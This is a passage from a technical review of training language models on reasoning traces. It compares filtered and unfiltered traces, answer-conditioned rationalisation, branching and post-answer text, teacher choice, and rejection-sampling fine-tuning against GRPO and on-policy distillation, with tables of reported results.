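|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 43% | 49% |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 45% | 47% |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | – | 16% | 36% |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 21% | 38% |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 18% | 34% |

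The paper's main point is that incorrect traces from a model taught students more than correct solutions from people. Because that comparison involves different writers, it is little help in judging filtering. The last two columns are more relevant, since they compare correct and incorrect traces from the same model. Students trained on the correct traces scored slightly lower on GSM8K and higher in all six of the other rows. On Countdown, with 7,131 training traces on each side, the correct traces roughly doubled the score. The gap there was 16 to 20 points for every student, which is much too large to be noise. The small gaps on GSM8K and MBPP could easily be noise, because those sets had only 594 and 354 traces and all the scores are the best that each student reached at any point in training.

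Countdown differs from school mathematics in two ways that could explain this. A failed solution to a mathematics problem still shows how to set up equations, and most of its lines are reusable. A failed Countdown trace uses the given numbers according to the rules but doesn't show how to reach the target, which is all that matters in the game, and it presumably also presents its wrong expression as the answer. Gandhi and colleagues' model did learn from failed Countdown searches, but the programs that wrote those searches did their arithmetic correctly and never reported a wrong result as a solution.

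The other difference is the students' prior exposure to the task. Their pretraining had included a great deal of ordinary mathematics, but all three scored zero on Countdown before training when the prompt had no worked examples, so they had to learn the task from the traces. Feng and colleagues' eigenvalue experiment fits the same pattern, since filtering helped a great deal there and that student also had to learn its task from the examples.

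Hard programming problems may fall between these cases. Gurung and colleagues' student learned from incorrect GROOT traces, but it learned more from far fewer correct ones.

### Right answers with wrong steps

An answer check also lets through flawed traces that end correctly, and these may harm the models trained on them. *EntroCoT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset. Jerry takes two 2-gram antacids that contain 5% zinc, then some 1-gram antacids that contain 15% zinc, for a total of 650 milligrams of zinc. How many of the smaller ones does he take? The dataset's solution counts only one of the large antacids, gets 3.67, and rounds down to 3 because nobody takes a fraction of a tablet. Counting both gives exactly 3.

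EntroCoT tries to remove such traces by checking whether each part of a solution brings the reader closer to the answer:

1. DeepSeek-R1 reads the solution and measures its uncertainty about each token. The method cuts the solution into five segments at uncertain points that lie well apart.
2. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, receives the problem with the first segment, then with the first two, and so on up to four. It completes the solution eight times from each point.
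3. The solution stays in the dataset only if the small model's success rate never falls from one point to the next.

The team applied this to NuminaMath, a collection of 859,000 worked solutions. The last two rows of the table are variants that cut the solutions in different places and otherwise work in the same way. The scores are averages on six mathematics tests:

| Training data | Solutions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
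|---|---|---|---|
| All of NuminaMath | 859,000 | 32.5% | 40.9% |
| EntroCoT | 480,000 | 35.2% | 46.1% |
| Cuts at random points | 515,000 | 33.1% | 40.7% |
| Cuts at uncertain points, not spread out | 395,000 | 32.8% | 39.2% |

With the full method, both students improved while training on little more than half of the data. On a second dataset, where the method removed only 13% of the solutions, both gained more than 2 points. These gains are larger than those from any answer filter in the mathematics experiments above, and they suggest that training on some solutions with correct answers makes students worse.

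One reason for caution, though, is that the comparison has no random subset of equal size. The variant with random cuts partly makes up for this by showing that shrinking the dataset doesn't help by itself. But that variant applies the same test to the same solutions, so it should catch many of the same flaws, and it is unclear why it brought almost no improvement. Li and colleagues think that random cuts often put a false claim and a later correction into one segment, which hides the false claim. Another reason for caution is that over 2 of Qwen's 5 points come from a single competition, AMC 2023, which has few problems.

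The filter selects for problems that are easy for the small model, as well as for sound solutions. Eight completions give a rough estimate of the success rate, so the rate will often seem to fall by chance. If a sound solution kept the true rate at 50% throughout, there would be only about an 11% chance that none of its four estimates was lower than the one before. A solution to a problem that the small model always solves would pass every time. The resulting shift toward easy problems could account for part of the gain.

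NuminaMath's solutions are short and direct. A long chain of thought that makes a mistake and then corrects it could fail this test even if the detour is useful. In the fence trace, the small model's chance of success would probably drop after "so there are 12 posts" and recover after the check on the shorter fence. If applied to long traces, EntroCoT might remove the examples of self-correction that developers want.

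### Learning a way of working

Yu and colleagues explain their results with what they call the behavioural hypothesis. On this view, students mainly learn from long traces how to break a problem down, keep a chain of steps going and check it, and they learn few new facts. Their test on problems the student could already solve supports this, as does the success of s1, where barely half of the training traces were judged correct. Dacheng Li, Shiyi Cao and others had argued for a similar view in *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025). They compared changes to the structure of traces with changes to their content, and concluded that structure is what matters.

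The hypothesis explains the contrast between mathematics and Countdown. On this hypothesis, flawed traces work nearly as well as sound ones in mathematics because the student already has the knowledge and only lacks the habit of using it at length, while in Countdown it lacks the knowledge and needs traces whose content is right. But the table of thoroughly flawed traces shows that content matters in mathematics too, once enough of it is false. Traces with invented lemmas made the student worse even when their steps were orderly.

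It also suggests that these experiments may understate the value of correctness for stronger students. Yu and colleagues' students scored between 7% and 20% before training and between 26% and 43% after it. Much of that gain probably comes from learning to write long, organised solutions and finish them properly, which students can learn equally well from correct or incorrect traces. A student that already does this has only its mistakes left to fix, and the experiments above offer little evidence about such students. *Hint Tuning* started from a strong student, but it mainly aimed to shorten the traces, and its comparison was too small to be conclusive. A better test would take a model already trained on a large set of long traces, continue training it on paired correct and incorrect traces for the same hard problems, and average the scores over many runs.

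## Why equally correct traces teach unequally well

Two traces can reach the same correct answer, yet models trained on them can perform very differently. Checking the answer doesn't reveal this difference, so researchers have looked at the prompt that produced the trace, how often the trace changes direction, what it contains after the answer, and which model wrote it.

### Reasoning towards an answer the model has seen

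STaR showed its model the correct answers to questions it kept failing and had it write reasoning to reach them, which Zelikman and colleagues called rationalisation. It then left those answers out of the training prompts. Rationalisation is tempting because it supplies traces for the hard problems that rejection sampling leaves out, and these answer-conditioned traces easily pass an answer check.

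For the fence problem, such a trace could read, "The answer should be 13. 60 divided by 5 is 12, so we need one more post." Every statement is true, but the model adds a post because it was given the total, and a student solving a new fence problem won't have it.

Jungseob Lee and colleagues measured the cost in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026). Qwen3-8B was both the teacher and the student:

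1. The model attempted a set of mathematics problems with an ordinary prompt, and again with a prompt that included the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it.
2. The team kept the first correct trace from each prompt, and only the problems that had one from both. That left 935 problems with two traces each.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set of traces. The settings were identical, and neither copy saw the answer in its training prompt.

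The scores below are averages over three training runs. Minerva is a set of graduate-level science and engineering problems.

| Test | Answer hidden from the teacher | Answer shown to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| Minerva | 48.7% | 38.5% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% |

Within MATH-500, the two students did equally well on the easiest of the five levels and about 20 points apart on the two hardest.

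Qwen3-8B already scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before this training, so training on its own ordinary traces produced no measurable gain. The experiment therefore mostly shows how much answer-conditioned traces can damage a strong model. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model, which was weaker, started at 79.6% and rose to 89.7% with ordinary traces and 82.4% with answer-conditioned ones. Answer-conditioned traces thus produced just over a quarter of the gain that ordinary traces did.

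Length doesn't explain the difference. The answer-conditioned traces were shorter for 732 of the 935 problems, so Lee and colleagues cut each ordinary trace to the length of its partner and kept the correct answer. A student trained on these shortened traces scored 95.0%.

At test time the pattern reversed. The student trained on answer-conditioned traces wrote about 17,900 characters per problem, compared with 13,900 for the other student. It gave no usable answer within the 32,768-token limit on 7.4% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student. On problems where both gave an answer, it was still 9.5 points less accurate. Lee and colleagues think it never learned to look for an answer it doesn't have. An ordinary trace is sampled from $p(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the problem, while an answer-conditioned trace is sampled from $p(y \mid x, a)$, where $a$ is the answer.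 A student can't reproduce the second distribution when $a$ is missing from the prompt.

The wording of the prompt mattered much more than the presence of the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive the solution first and state the answer only at the end, the loss on MATH-500 fell from 16.2 points to 4.3. With two neutral prompts, which showed the answer without asking the model to argue for it, the losses were 1.3 and 0.7 points. (These two students had a slightly different training set-up, in which a student trained on ordinary traces scored 96.2% in a single run, so the true losses may be about a point larger.) Hidden help in a prompt isn't harmful in itself. The hidden instructions in GROOT suggest an approach and leave the model to find the answer, and students improved a lot when trained on the resulting traces.

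### The line that gives the answer away

To see how the prompt changes the traces, Lee and colleagues counted how often the correct answer appears in the first 20% of the working. It did so in 47.4% of the answer-conditioned traces and 26.6% of the ordinary ones. The rate for ordinary traces is no doubt high partly because an answer such as 2 can turn up early by chance. The count is therefore useful for comparing two large sets of traces but not for judging a single trace.

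The team then divided the answer-conditioned traces into 438 that mentioned the answer early and 497 that didn't, and trained a student on each group. Over three runs, the student trained on early mentions averaged 67% on MATH-500, and the other averaged 85%. Students trained on ordinary traces for the same two groups of problems scored 94.0% and 94.8%, so the choice of problems didn't cause the gap.

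In a further test, the team deleted the line in each of the 438 traces where the answer first appears. This typically removed only 1.4% of the text, but it raised the student's score from 64.2% to 88.8%. One possible reason is that when the answer comes at the start, the student trains on every later step with the answer already in its context.

The student trained on answer-conditioned traces also learned to state its own final answer early. On MATH-500, with no answer in the prompt, it did so in 48.7% of its solutions, compared with 36.5% for the other student.

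Seeing the answer affects some models more than others, and this makes the damage fairly predictable. Across eight models, the rise in early answers had a correlation of 0.96 with the drop in MATH-500 score. DeepSeek's distilled Llama model showed no rise and lost 1.2 points. From the other models' results, Lee and colleagues predicted a drop of 17.4 points for NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron-8B before training it, and the actual drop was 17.6. Their prediction for Qwen3-1.7B was less accurate, at 24.4 points against an actual 29.8. Eight models are few, and the team left out a ninth because both of its students fell below 5%. Still, a developer can measure the rise in early answers on a small sample of traces before training anything.

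Most developers who use rationalisation apply it only to the problems that sampling fails to solve, as STaR did, and the loss in accuracy is then smaller. When Lee and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, 45.8% of the training traces were answer-conditioned, and the student scored 91.2% on MATH-500. Leaving those traces out raised the score to 95.2%, even though the student then trained on fewer problems. With DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, including them lowered the score by 1.5 points.

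Rationalisation did help in the original STaR experiment, but that experiment used commonsense questions with five options, and Lee and colleagues found that answer-conditioned traces did no harm on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA Diamond, the student trained on these traces scored 40.2% and the other student scored 37.6%. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, they scored 54.0% and 54.8%. Both differences are within the noise. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that picking an option takes little derivation. That is plausible for commonsense questions, but many GPQA questions need several steps of physics or chemistry, so the answer format may also matter in some other way.

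Lee and colleagues found a similar result in programming, where the teacher saw a reference solution instead of an answer. They kept only traces that ended in a program that passed its tests. On a version of MBPP with stricter tests, the student trained on traces from this teacher scored 58.8%, compared with 68.3% for the student whose teacher had seen no solution.

### Branching without following through

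Answer-conditioned traces are an unusual case, since the teacher had information the student will lack. Large differences also appear between traces that two strong models wrote under the same conditions. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Zhaoyi Li, Xiangyu Xi and colleagues gave about 500,000 hard mathematics problems to DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1, and to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The two teachers perform about equally well. The team kept only traces with correct answers, on identical sets of problems, and trained four students on each teacher's traces. These are the average scores on five mathematics tests:

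| Student | R1 traces | gpt-oss traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |

The gap is consistent, and it is too large to be noise given 10 to 32 runs on each of the small competition tests. It remained when Li, Xi and colleagues trained for up to three times as many steps. Raising the output limit from 32,000 to 96,000 tokens didn't close it for any of the three students that could use the higher limit, so running out of space for R1's longer traces doesn't fully explain the gap.

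To compare the traces, the team had another model label every step. In R1's traces, 33.3% of the steps proposed a new idea or an alternative approach, compared with 22.5% in gpt-oss's. Steps that continued the current line of reasoning made up 62.0% of R1's steps and 74.6% of gpt-oss's. A proposal was immediately followed by another proposal 53% of the time in R1's traces and 34% of the time in gpt-oss's. An exaggerated example for the fence problem would be: "Perhaps I should draw it. Or maybe there's a formula. Alternatively, I could count the gaps." These ideas aren't wrong, but none has yet brought the solution closer. Qwen3-8B was more likely to write such strings of proposals after training on R1's traces than after training on gpt-oss's.

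Li, Xi and colleagues next deleted 10% of the steps at random from every trace and trained new students. The deletions clearly hurt students trained on gpt-oss traces, but those trained on R1 traces lost little and improved on a few tests, which suggests that many of R1's steps contributed nothing to the solution.

If so, removing the traces with the most branching should help. The team ranked R1's traces by the share of steps containing words such as "Perhaps", "Another" and "Alternatively", and trained students on different parts of the ranking. The results for Qwen3-8B were as follows:

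| Training traces | AIME 2025 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| All R1 traces | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| The half with the least branching | 59.1% | 59.6% |
| The half with the most branching | 52.3% | 56.2% |
| All but the longest 20% | 46.9% | 54.5% |
| All gpt-oss traces | 58.9% | 62.7% |

The student gained 5.1 points on AIME 2025 while training on half of the data. Dropping the longest traces instead lowered the score, perhaps because they come mostly from the hardest problems. Filtering by length as a rough sign of wasted reasoning would therefore remove the wrong traces.

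But branching seems to explain only part of the difference. On AIME 2025, the filtered R1 traces did as well as the gpt-oss traces, but on the five-test average they closed less than half of the gap. Qwen2.5-7B also improved less, gaining 1.2 points on average from the least-branching half. Ranking by branching doesn't keep the problems the same, so the two halves may differ in subject or difficulty as well as in style.

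These results can be reconciled with the benefit that Kim and colleagues found from traces with dead ends. Their traces followed each wrong attempt through to an answer before going back, and their Llama student hardly ever backtracked before training. R1's traces change direction far more often, and many of those changes come before the model has worked anything out. A student could well benefit from seeing how to leave a failed attempt and still be harmed by seeing ideas dropped as soon as they appear.

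### Carrying on after the answer

A trace can also continue after it has solved the problem. Suppose the fence trace reaches 13 posts by a sound argument, then continues, "But wait, maybe the ends don't count. Let me try a 20-metre fence," and arrives at 13 again. The answer check accepts the whole trace, and the student learns to write the unnecessary check along with the solution.

*Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this extra text does harm. The study used traces with correct answers, written by a large Qwen model and a DeepSeek model, for 4,780 problems or attempts from a public mathematics dataset. Qwen3.5-27B marked the sentences that came after the answer already had enough support. It could only delete text, so the remaining reasoning and the final answer did not change.

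The team first examined the deleted text with two measurements. For the first, an evaluator model reads the first $t$ sentences of the trace, $s_1, \dots, s_t$, and the team computes how surprising it finds the correct answer $a$, averaged over the answer's $L$ tokens:

$$-\frac{\log p(a \mid s_1, \dots, s_t)}{L}.$$

This quantity fell steadily through the part of the trace that the editor kept, as the reasoning made the answer easier to predict. It rose again in the deleted part, so on average the extra checking made the right answer harder for the evaluator to predict.

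The second measurement concerns the evaluator's internal state, a long list of numbers that changes with each sentence it reads. He and colleagues measured how far each sentence moved this state towards its value at the end of the trace. Sentences in the deleted part moved it about half as far as sentences in the kept part. This result is harder to interpret than the first, because nobody knows how closely such movement corresponds to progress in an argument, and the paper treats it only as a rough indicator.

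The stronger evidence comes from training. He and colleagues also built a cheaper version of the editor, a 0.5-billion-parameter model with small added networks that predict where to cut. They trained it on one teacher's traces and used it on the other's. The scores are averages over MATH-500, AMC 2023 and GSM8K:

| Student | Teacher | Untouched traces | Cut by the editor | Cut by the small model |
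|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen | 36.3% | 45.7% | 45.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | DeepSeek | 41.1% | 49.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Qwen | 81.4% | 83.5% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek | 81.3% | 83.3% | 82.6% |

Llama clearly benefits, gaining 12 to 13 points on the 500 problems of MATH-500. The benefit to the Qwen student is doubtful because nearly all of its improvement comes from two or three more correct answers on AMC 2023, each score is from a single run, and in one case the small model's cuts made the student worse.

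Llama's answers also became much shorter with the Qwen teacher's traces, their average length falling from 3,479 to 1,906. A weak student that learns to keep reasoning may doubt and abandon correct answers, or never finish. The Qwen student wrote short answers whichever traces it trained on, so it had much less to gain. The main results don't include the untrained students, so part of Llama's gain could come from training that did less damage, not from learning more.

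Shortening the traces didn't help by itself. When He and colleagues cut the DeepSeek traces at random points, removing as much text on average as the small model had, Llama scored 29.0%, compared with 41.1% with untouched traces. A random cut often removes reasoning that the answer depends on.

Cutting traces after the answer could still teach a student model to stop too early. The editor works on traces that have already passed an answer check, so it only removes checks of correct results. On a new problem, the student's first result may be wrong. If its training traces always stop at the first well-supported answer, it may also stop at answers that only look well supported. The three tests here show no sign of this problem for Llama, but they are mostly easier than AIME, and first answers are wrong more often on harder problems.

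### A stronger model can be a worse teacher

Developers usually pick the strongest model they can afford as the teacher. Guha and colleagues compared three teachers on the same questions, with the same sampling settings and 31,600 examples for each. These are the student's average scores on all eight tests:

| Teacher | Programming questions | Mathematics questions |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2% | 44.2% |
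| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3% | 41.6% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0% | 30.6% |

QwQ-32B was also the best teacher in science, even though R1 scores higher on most of these tests. R1 leads QwQ by 8 points on GPQA Diamond, 9 on CodeElo (a programming test) and 23 on JEEBench (questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam).

The team had stopped filtering answers by this comparison, so correctness wasn't held fixed. This makes the result more striking, since the stronger model presumably gave more correct answers. But the advantage was uneven. When both students trained on mathematics questions, QwQ's scored 6.8 points higher than R1's on the mathematics tests and 4 points lower on the programming tests.

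The student trained on programming answers from Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, scored 0.5% on the programming tests, compared with 27.2% for R1's student. A score so close to zero looks more like a formatting problem, such as programs the tests couldn't run, than poor reasoning. A developer would find such a fault only by training a student.

### Does closeness to the student explain it?

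A popular explanation is that students learn best from traces close to what they would write themselves. This would explain the OpenThoughts results, since QwQ-32B and the student both belong to the Qwen family, while R1 and Phi-4 don't. It would also explain why Gurung and colleagues' student gained more from its own varied solutions than from those of a teacher many times its size.

The obvious measure of closeness is the student's average loss on the traces, and by that measure the experiment with R1 and gpt-oss contradicts the explanation. During training, the students' loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 on R1's traces and at about 0.6 on those from gpt-oss. R1's traces were therefore easier for all four students to predict, yet the students did worse when trained on them. Llama-3.1-8B scored 21 points lower.

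Li, Xi and colleagues traced the paradox to the mix of tokens in the traces. After training on R1's traces, Qwen3-8B had a loss below 0.1 on about 75% of their tokens, meaning it gave each of them a probability above 0.9. These are routine tokens, such as the digits in a simple sum. The tokens that were still hard to predict, such as "Perhaps" and "Another" in R1's traces and "Thus" and "yields" in those from gpt-oss, tended to mark a turn in the reasoning. On representative tokens of this kind, the average losses were fairly close, at 1.5 for R1 and 1.8 for gpt-oss. R1's overall average was low mainly because its traces contain more routine text between the turns.

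So average loss is a poor guide to a good teacher. Closeness in some other sense may still matter, but loss at the turning points alone doesn't explain the difference either. Before training, Qwen3-8B's loss on those tokens was 3.5 for R1 and 4.1 for gpt-oss, so gpt-oss, the better teacher, was still harder to predict. Developers can't simply prefer high-loss traces, though. The text that He and colleagues removed was also hard to predict, sentence by sentence, and Llama did better without it.

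In Lee and colleagues' experiments on answer-conditioned traces, whether the teacher had to find the answer mattered much more than which model the teacher was. Qwen3-8B scored 94.0% and 93.0% on MATH-500 after training on ordinary traces from Llama-Nemotron-8B and GLM-Z1-9B, two models from other families, but only 78.9% after training on answer-conditioned traces that it had written itself. When the other two models saw the answer first, their traces also lowered the student's score, by 14.8 and 10.2 points.

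A student also has little to learn from a trace that is too close to what it would have written anyway. Training Qwen3-8B on its own ordinary traces left its score unchanged. Li, Xi and colleagues cite several studies that treat compatibility as a balance, in which a good trace is familiar enough for the student to follow but still contains something new. That fits most of the results better than closeness alone, but the idea is loose, and a developer could not have used it to choose gpt-oss over R1 in advance.

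### Exact traces and summaries

Many commercial reasoning models show users a summary of their working instead of the full trace. Since a summary can be correct but leave out steps, comparing the two can test whether students need all the steps. OpenAI reported such a comparison for coding and defensive security work in November 2026. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) says that students given exact traces outperformed students given high-level summaries, after supervised fine-tuning and a small amount of reinforcement learning.

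O'Shei gives no figures for the gap, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the finding agrees with the deletion experiments. Deleting a tenth of the steps in the gpt-oss traces made students worse, and a high-level summary leaves out far more than a tenth. Students seem to need every step that the solution depends on but not the other steps, which may even hurt weak students.

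The finding is one reason AI companies hide full traces, which a competitor could use to train a model cheaply. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (2026) also presents protecting exact traces as a cyber safety measure, because security skills can serve attackers as well as defenders. Outside developers therefore depend largely on models that show their full working, such as R1, QwQ and gpt-oss. Their choice among these can change the trained model's score by several points, even when every trace ends in the right answer.

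## Filtered imitation compared with reinforcement learning

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) and reinforcement learning can use the same problems and verifier, but reinforcement learning can also learn from the traces that RFT discards. Developers who use one method after the other need to know what each contributes.

### How GRPO uses a group of attempts

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the reinforcement-learning method that DeepSeek used for R1. At each step, the model makes a group of $G$ attempts at a problem, and the verifier gives each attempt a reward $r_i$, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage of an attempt compares its reward with the rest of the group:

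$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage.

For a group of eight, the formula gives these values:

| Correct attempts | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one | Traces RFT would keep |
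|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 1 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 7 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 8 |

When all eight attempts at a problem get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. GRPO therefore filters problems automatically. A problem with a pass rate of 0.5 produces both correct and incorrect attempts 99% of the time, but one with a pass rate of 0.05 or 0.95 does so only 34% of the time.

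RFT would take seven times as many traces from a problem with seven correct attempts as from a problem with one. GRPO gives the correct attempts at the two problems the same total weight, since each of the seven has a weight of about 0.38 and the single one has a weight of about 2.65. GRPO therefore doesn't share RFT's bias towards easy problems.

### The same puzzles with both methods

Chaudhry tested whether GRPO outperforms RFT because of the problems it learns from. If so, RFT should catch up when trained on problems that give GRPO groups with both correct and incorrect answers. Chaudhry used both methods to train Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of the number puzzles described earlier: 100 easy puzzles, 100 of mixed difficulty, and the 73 puzzles from the mixed set that the base model had solved one to seven times in eight attempts.

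In every GRPO run, the current model generated 19,200 attempts over 300 steps. RFT used 192 attempts per puzzle from the base model, for a total of 19,200 on the sets of 100 puzzles and 14,016 on the set of 73. Chaudhry tried nine settings for each version of RFT and kept the best, but ran GRPO with a single untuned recipe. The scores are averages over three training runs, measured on 300 new puzzles. The base model scored 67.3%.

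| Training puzzles | RFT | GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points |
| 100 mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points |
| 73 sometimes solved | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |

Choosing the puzzles in advance did not help RFT, although Chaudhry had predicted before any training that it would recover most of GRPO's advantage. Nor did it help GRPO, which was already skipping uninformative puzzles. On the mixed set, the share of groups in which all eight attempts agreed rose from under 30% early in training to over 60% by the end.

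RFT also learns from old samples. The three rounds of sampling and training described earlier recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, or about 30%, although that gain is not much larger than the variation between machines. The other 70% could come from learning from failures, sampling 300 times instead of 3, a higher learning rate or the additional attempts, which the experiment doesn't separate.

Most of GRPO's gain came from hard puzzles. After GRPO training on the mixed set, the model solved 58.0% of the hard test puzzles, compared with 29.0% for the base model and at most 29.7% for any version of RFT. GRPO made the model more reliable but did not widen the range of puzzles it could solve. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles, the base model solved 98, slightly more than any GRPO model.

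These results cover one kind of synthetic puzzle and one model. The RFT baseline was also weak, since it barely improved on the base model. It had no limit on the number of traces per puzzle, and a limit might have helped with the hard puzzles, where GRPO gained most.

### When filtered imitation keeps up

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller gap. Its RAFT method repeats RFT many times, with new samples from the current model in each iteration. RAFT++ adds two features from reinforcement learning. It reweights each token by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability when the trace was sampled, and it limits the ratio's effect on each update.

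They compared these with GRPO and with Reinforce, an older method that rewards a right answer with +1 and a wrong one with −1, without comparing attempts in a group. The scores are averages on three mathematics tests, with 16 attempts per problem:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
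| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ learned only from correct traces and finished within a point of GRPO on both models. It improved faster at first but slowed after about 100 iterations. By then its entropy, which measures how varied the model's next-token choices are, had fallen much further than GRPO's. A model that always tries the same approach finds few new solutions to learn from. Learning from incorrect traces as well seems to help GRPO partly by keeping its attempts varied.

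Training on wrong attempts did not always help. Reinforce learned from them as well as from correct ones, but did worse than RAFT++ on both models. It improved considerably when Xiong and colleagues removed the problems on which every attempt had failed. On those problems, Reinforce makes every attempt less likely and has no correct one to make more likely. GRPO ignores these problems, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that this accounts for most of its advantage over Reinforce.

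Differences in sampling and in the number of problems could explain why the two studies got different results. Xiong and colleagues took new samples in every iteration and drew on about 860,000 problems. Chaudhry trained the RFT model on at most 100 puzzles, using the same saved traces several times. Filtered imitation seems to work well when the traces are fresh and there are many problems. Chaudhry's three rounds of sampling closed only part of the gap, but nobody has tested RFT on those puzzles with new samples at every step.

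### Finding the step that went wrong

GRPO penalises every token of a failed attempt, including the good steps before the mistake. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, tried to target the mistake itself. The advantage of a step, in their method, is

$$A(\text{step}) = Q(\text{after the step}) - Q(\text{before it}),$$

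where $Q$ is the chance of reaching the right answer from that point, estimated from rollouts. Suppose a model that has found the 12 gaps in the fence reaches 13 posts 90% of the time, but only 30% of the time after it writes "so there are 12 posts". That step has an advantage of −0.6, while the division before it has done no harm.

The team started with mathematics problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on them. They then compared two ways of using the student's own attempts:

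- RFT on its correct solutions worked as well as doubling the number of synthetic problems.
- Training on its failures as well worked as well as having eight times as many. For each failed attempt, the team found the first step from which the model was least likely to recover. They trained the model to prefer a correct solution to the failed attempt up to that step.

The choice of pairs mattered. Pairing whole correct solutions with whole incorrect ones, the usual practice, brought no improvement over the fine-tuned model.

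RFT also stopped improving as the team added more correct solutions to the same problems, and on grade-school problems it got worse. The team blamed wrong or irrelevant steps that the answer check had missed. To test this, they inserted steps that usually lead to failure into solutions that still ended correctly. A student trained with RFT on these solutions did worse than the model that had written them.

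Setlur and colleagues also prove that training on pairs of steps can be equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by its advantage. The proof requires both steps in a pair to follow the same partial solution, and the better step to be sampled according to its advantage. Their practical method only approximates this, and it depends on good estimates of $Q$, which take many rollouts.

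### A theoretical case against pure imitation

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches as models write longer traces. The paper calls a method "verifier-free" if it trains a student to imitate correct traces and gives it no rewards. RFT counts as verifier-free even though it uses a verifier to pick the traces. A "verifier-based" method collects rewards for the base model's own attempts, successful or not, and trains the model to earn more of them.

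Their reward is unusual. With a limit of $H$ tokens, an attempt earns 1 for every token from the moment it reaches the answer, so it earns more for getting there sooner. With $n$ training traces, they show that the shortfall from the best achievable policy grows as follows:

$$\text{imitation: at least about } \frac{H}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{with rewards: at most about } \frac{H}{n}.$$

With 100 times as much data, the first quantity falls by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 100. If the data grows in proportion to the token limit $H$, the gap between the two methods grows with $\sqrt{H}$.

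The result rests on several assumptions:

- The base model's traces vary a lot in how quickly they reach the answer. Setlur and colleagues call this heterogeneity.
- The base model has a reasonable chance of writing a trace that does clearly better than its average.
- The expert that the student imitates is not too different from the base model.

The bound for imitation is also a worst case, so it shows that some experts are hard to imitate but doesn't show that every dataset will be. Intuitively, a student that imitates both short and meandering solutions has to learn all of them, while a student trained with a reward can learn which to prefer.

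The experiments only partly support the theory. In a toy task, reinforcement learning beat imitation when the base model's traces varied widely and did worse when they didn't. On MATH, the researchers trained a verifier to pick the best of several answers instead of running reinforcement learning. This method needed about an eighth as much test-time compute as a model trained to imitate stitched search traces. Imitation again did better on the problems where solutions varied least.

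### A teacher that scores the student's own work

Imitation gives the student a target for every token, but the text comes from another model or an earlier version of itself. GRPO uses the student's current text but gives only one reward per attempt. On-policy distillation combines the two, as the AI company Thinking Machines described in October 2025 in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*:

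1. The student writes an attempt.
2. The teacher reads it and computes the probability it would have given to each of the student's tokens.
3. Each token gets the reward $\log p_{\text{teacher}} - \log p_{\text{student}}$, and the student trains on these rewards.

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is −2.3. The largest penalties tend to fall where the reasoning starts to go wrong. In one example, the student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalises the phrases that start this line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which follows predictably from them. The method needs no answer key, but the developer must have access to the teacher's token probabilities.

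Thinking Machines cites a comparison from Alibaba's Qwen3 report. Both methods started from a model that had already trained on a teacher's traces:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's traces only | 55.0% | not reported |
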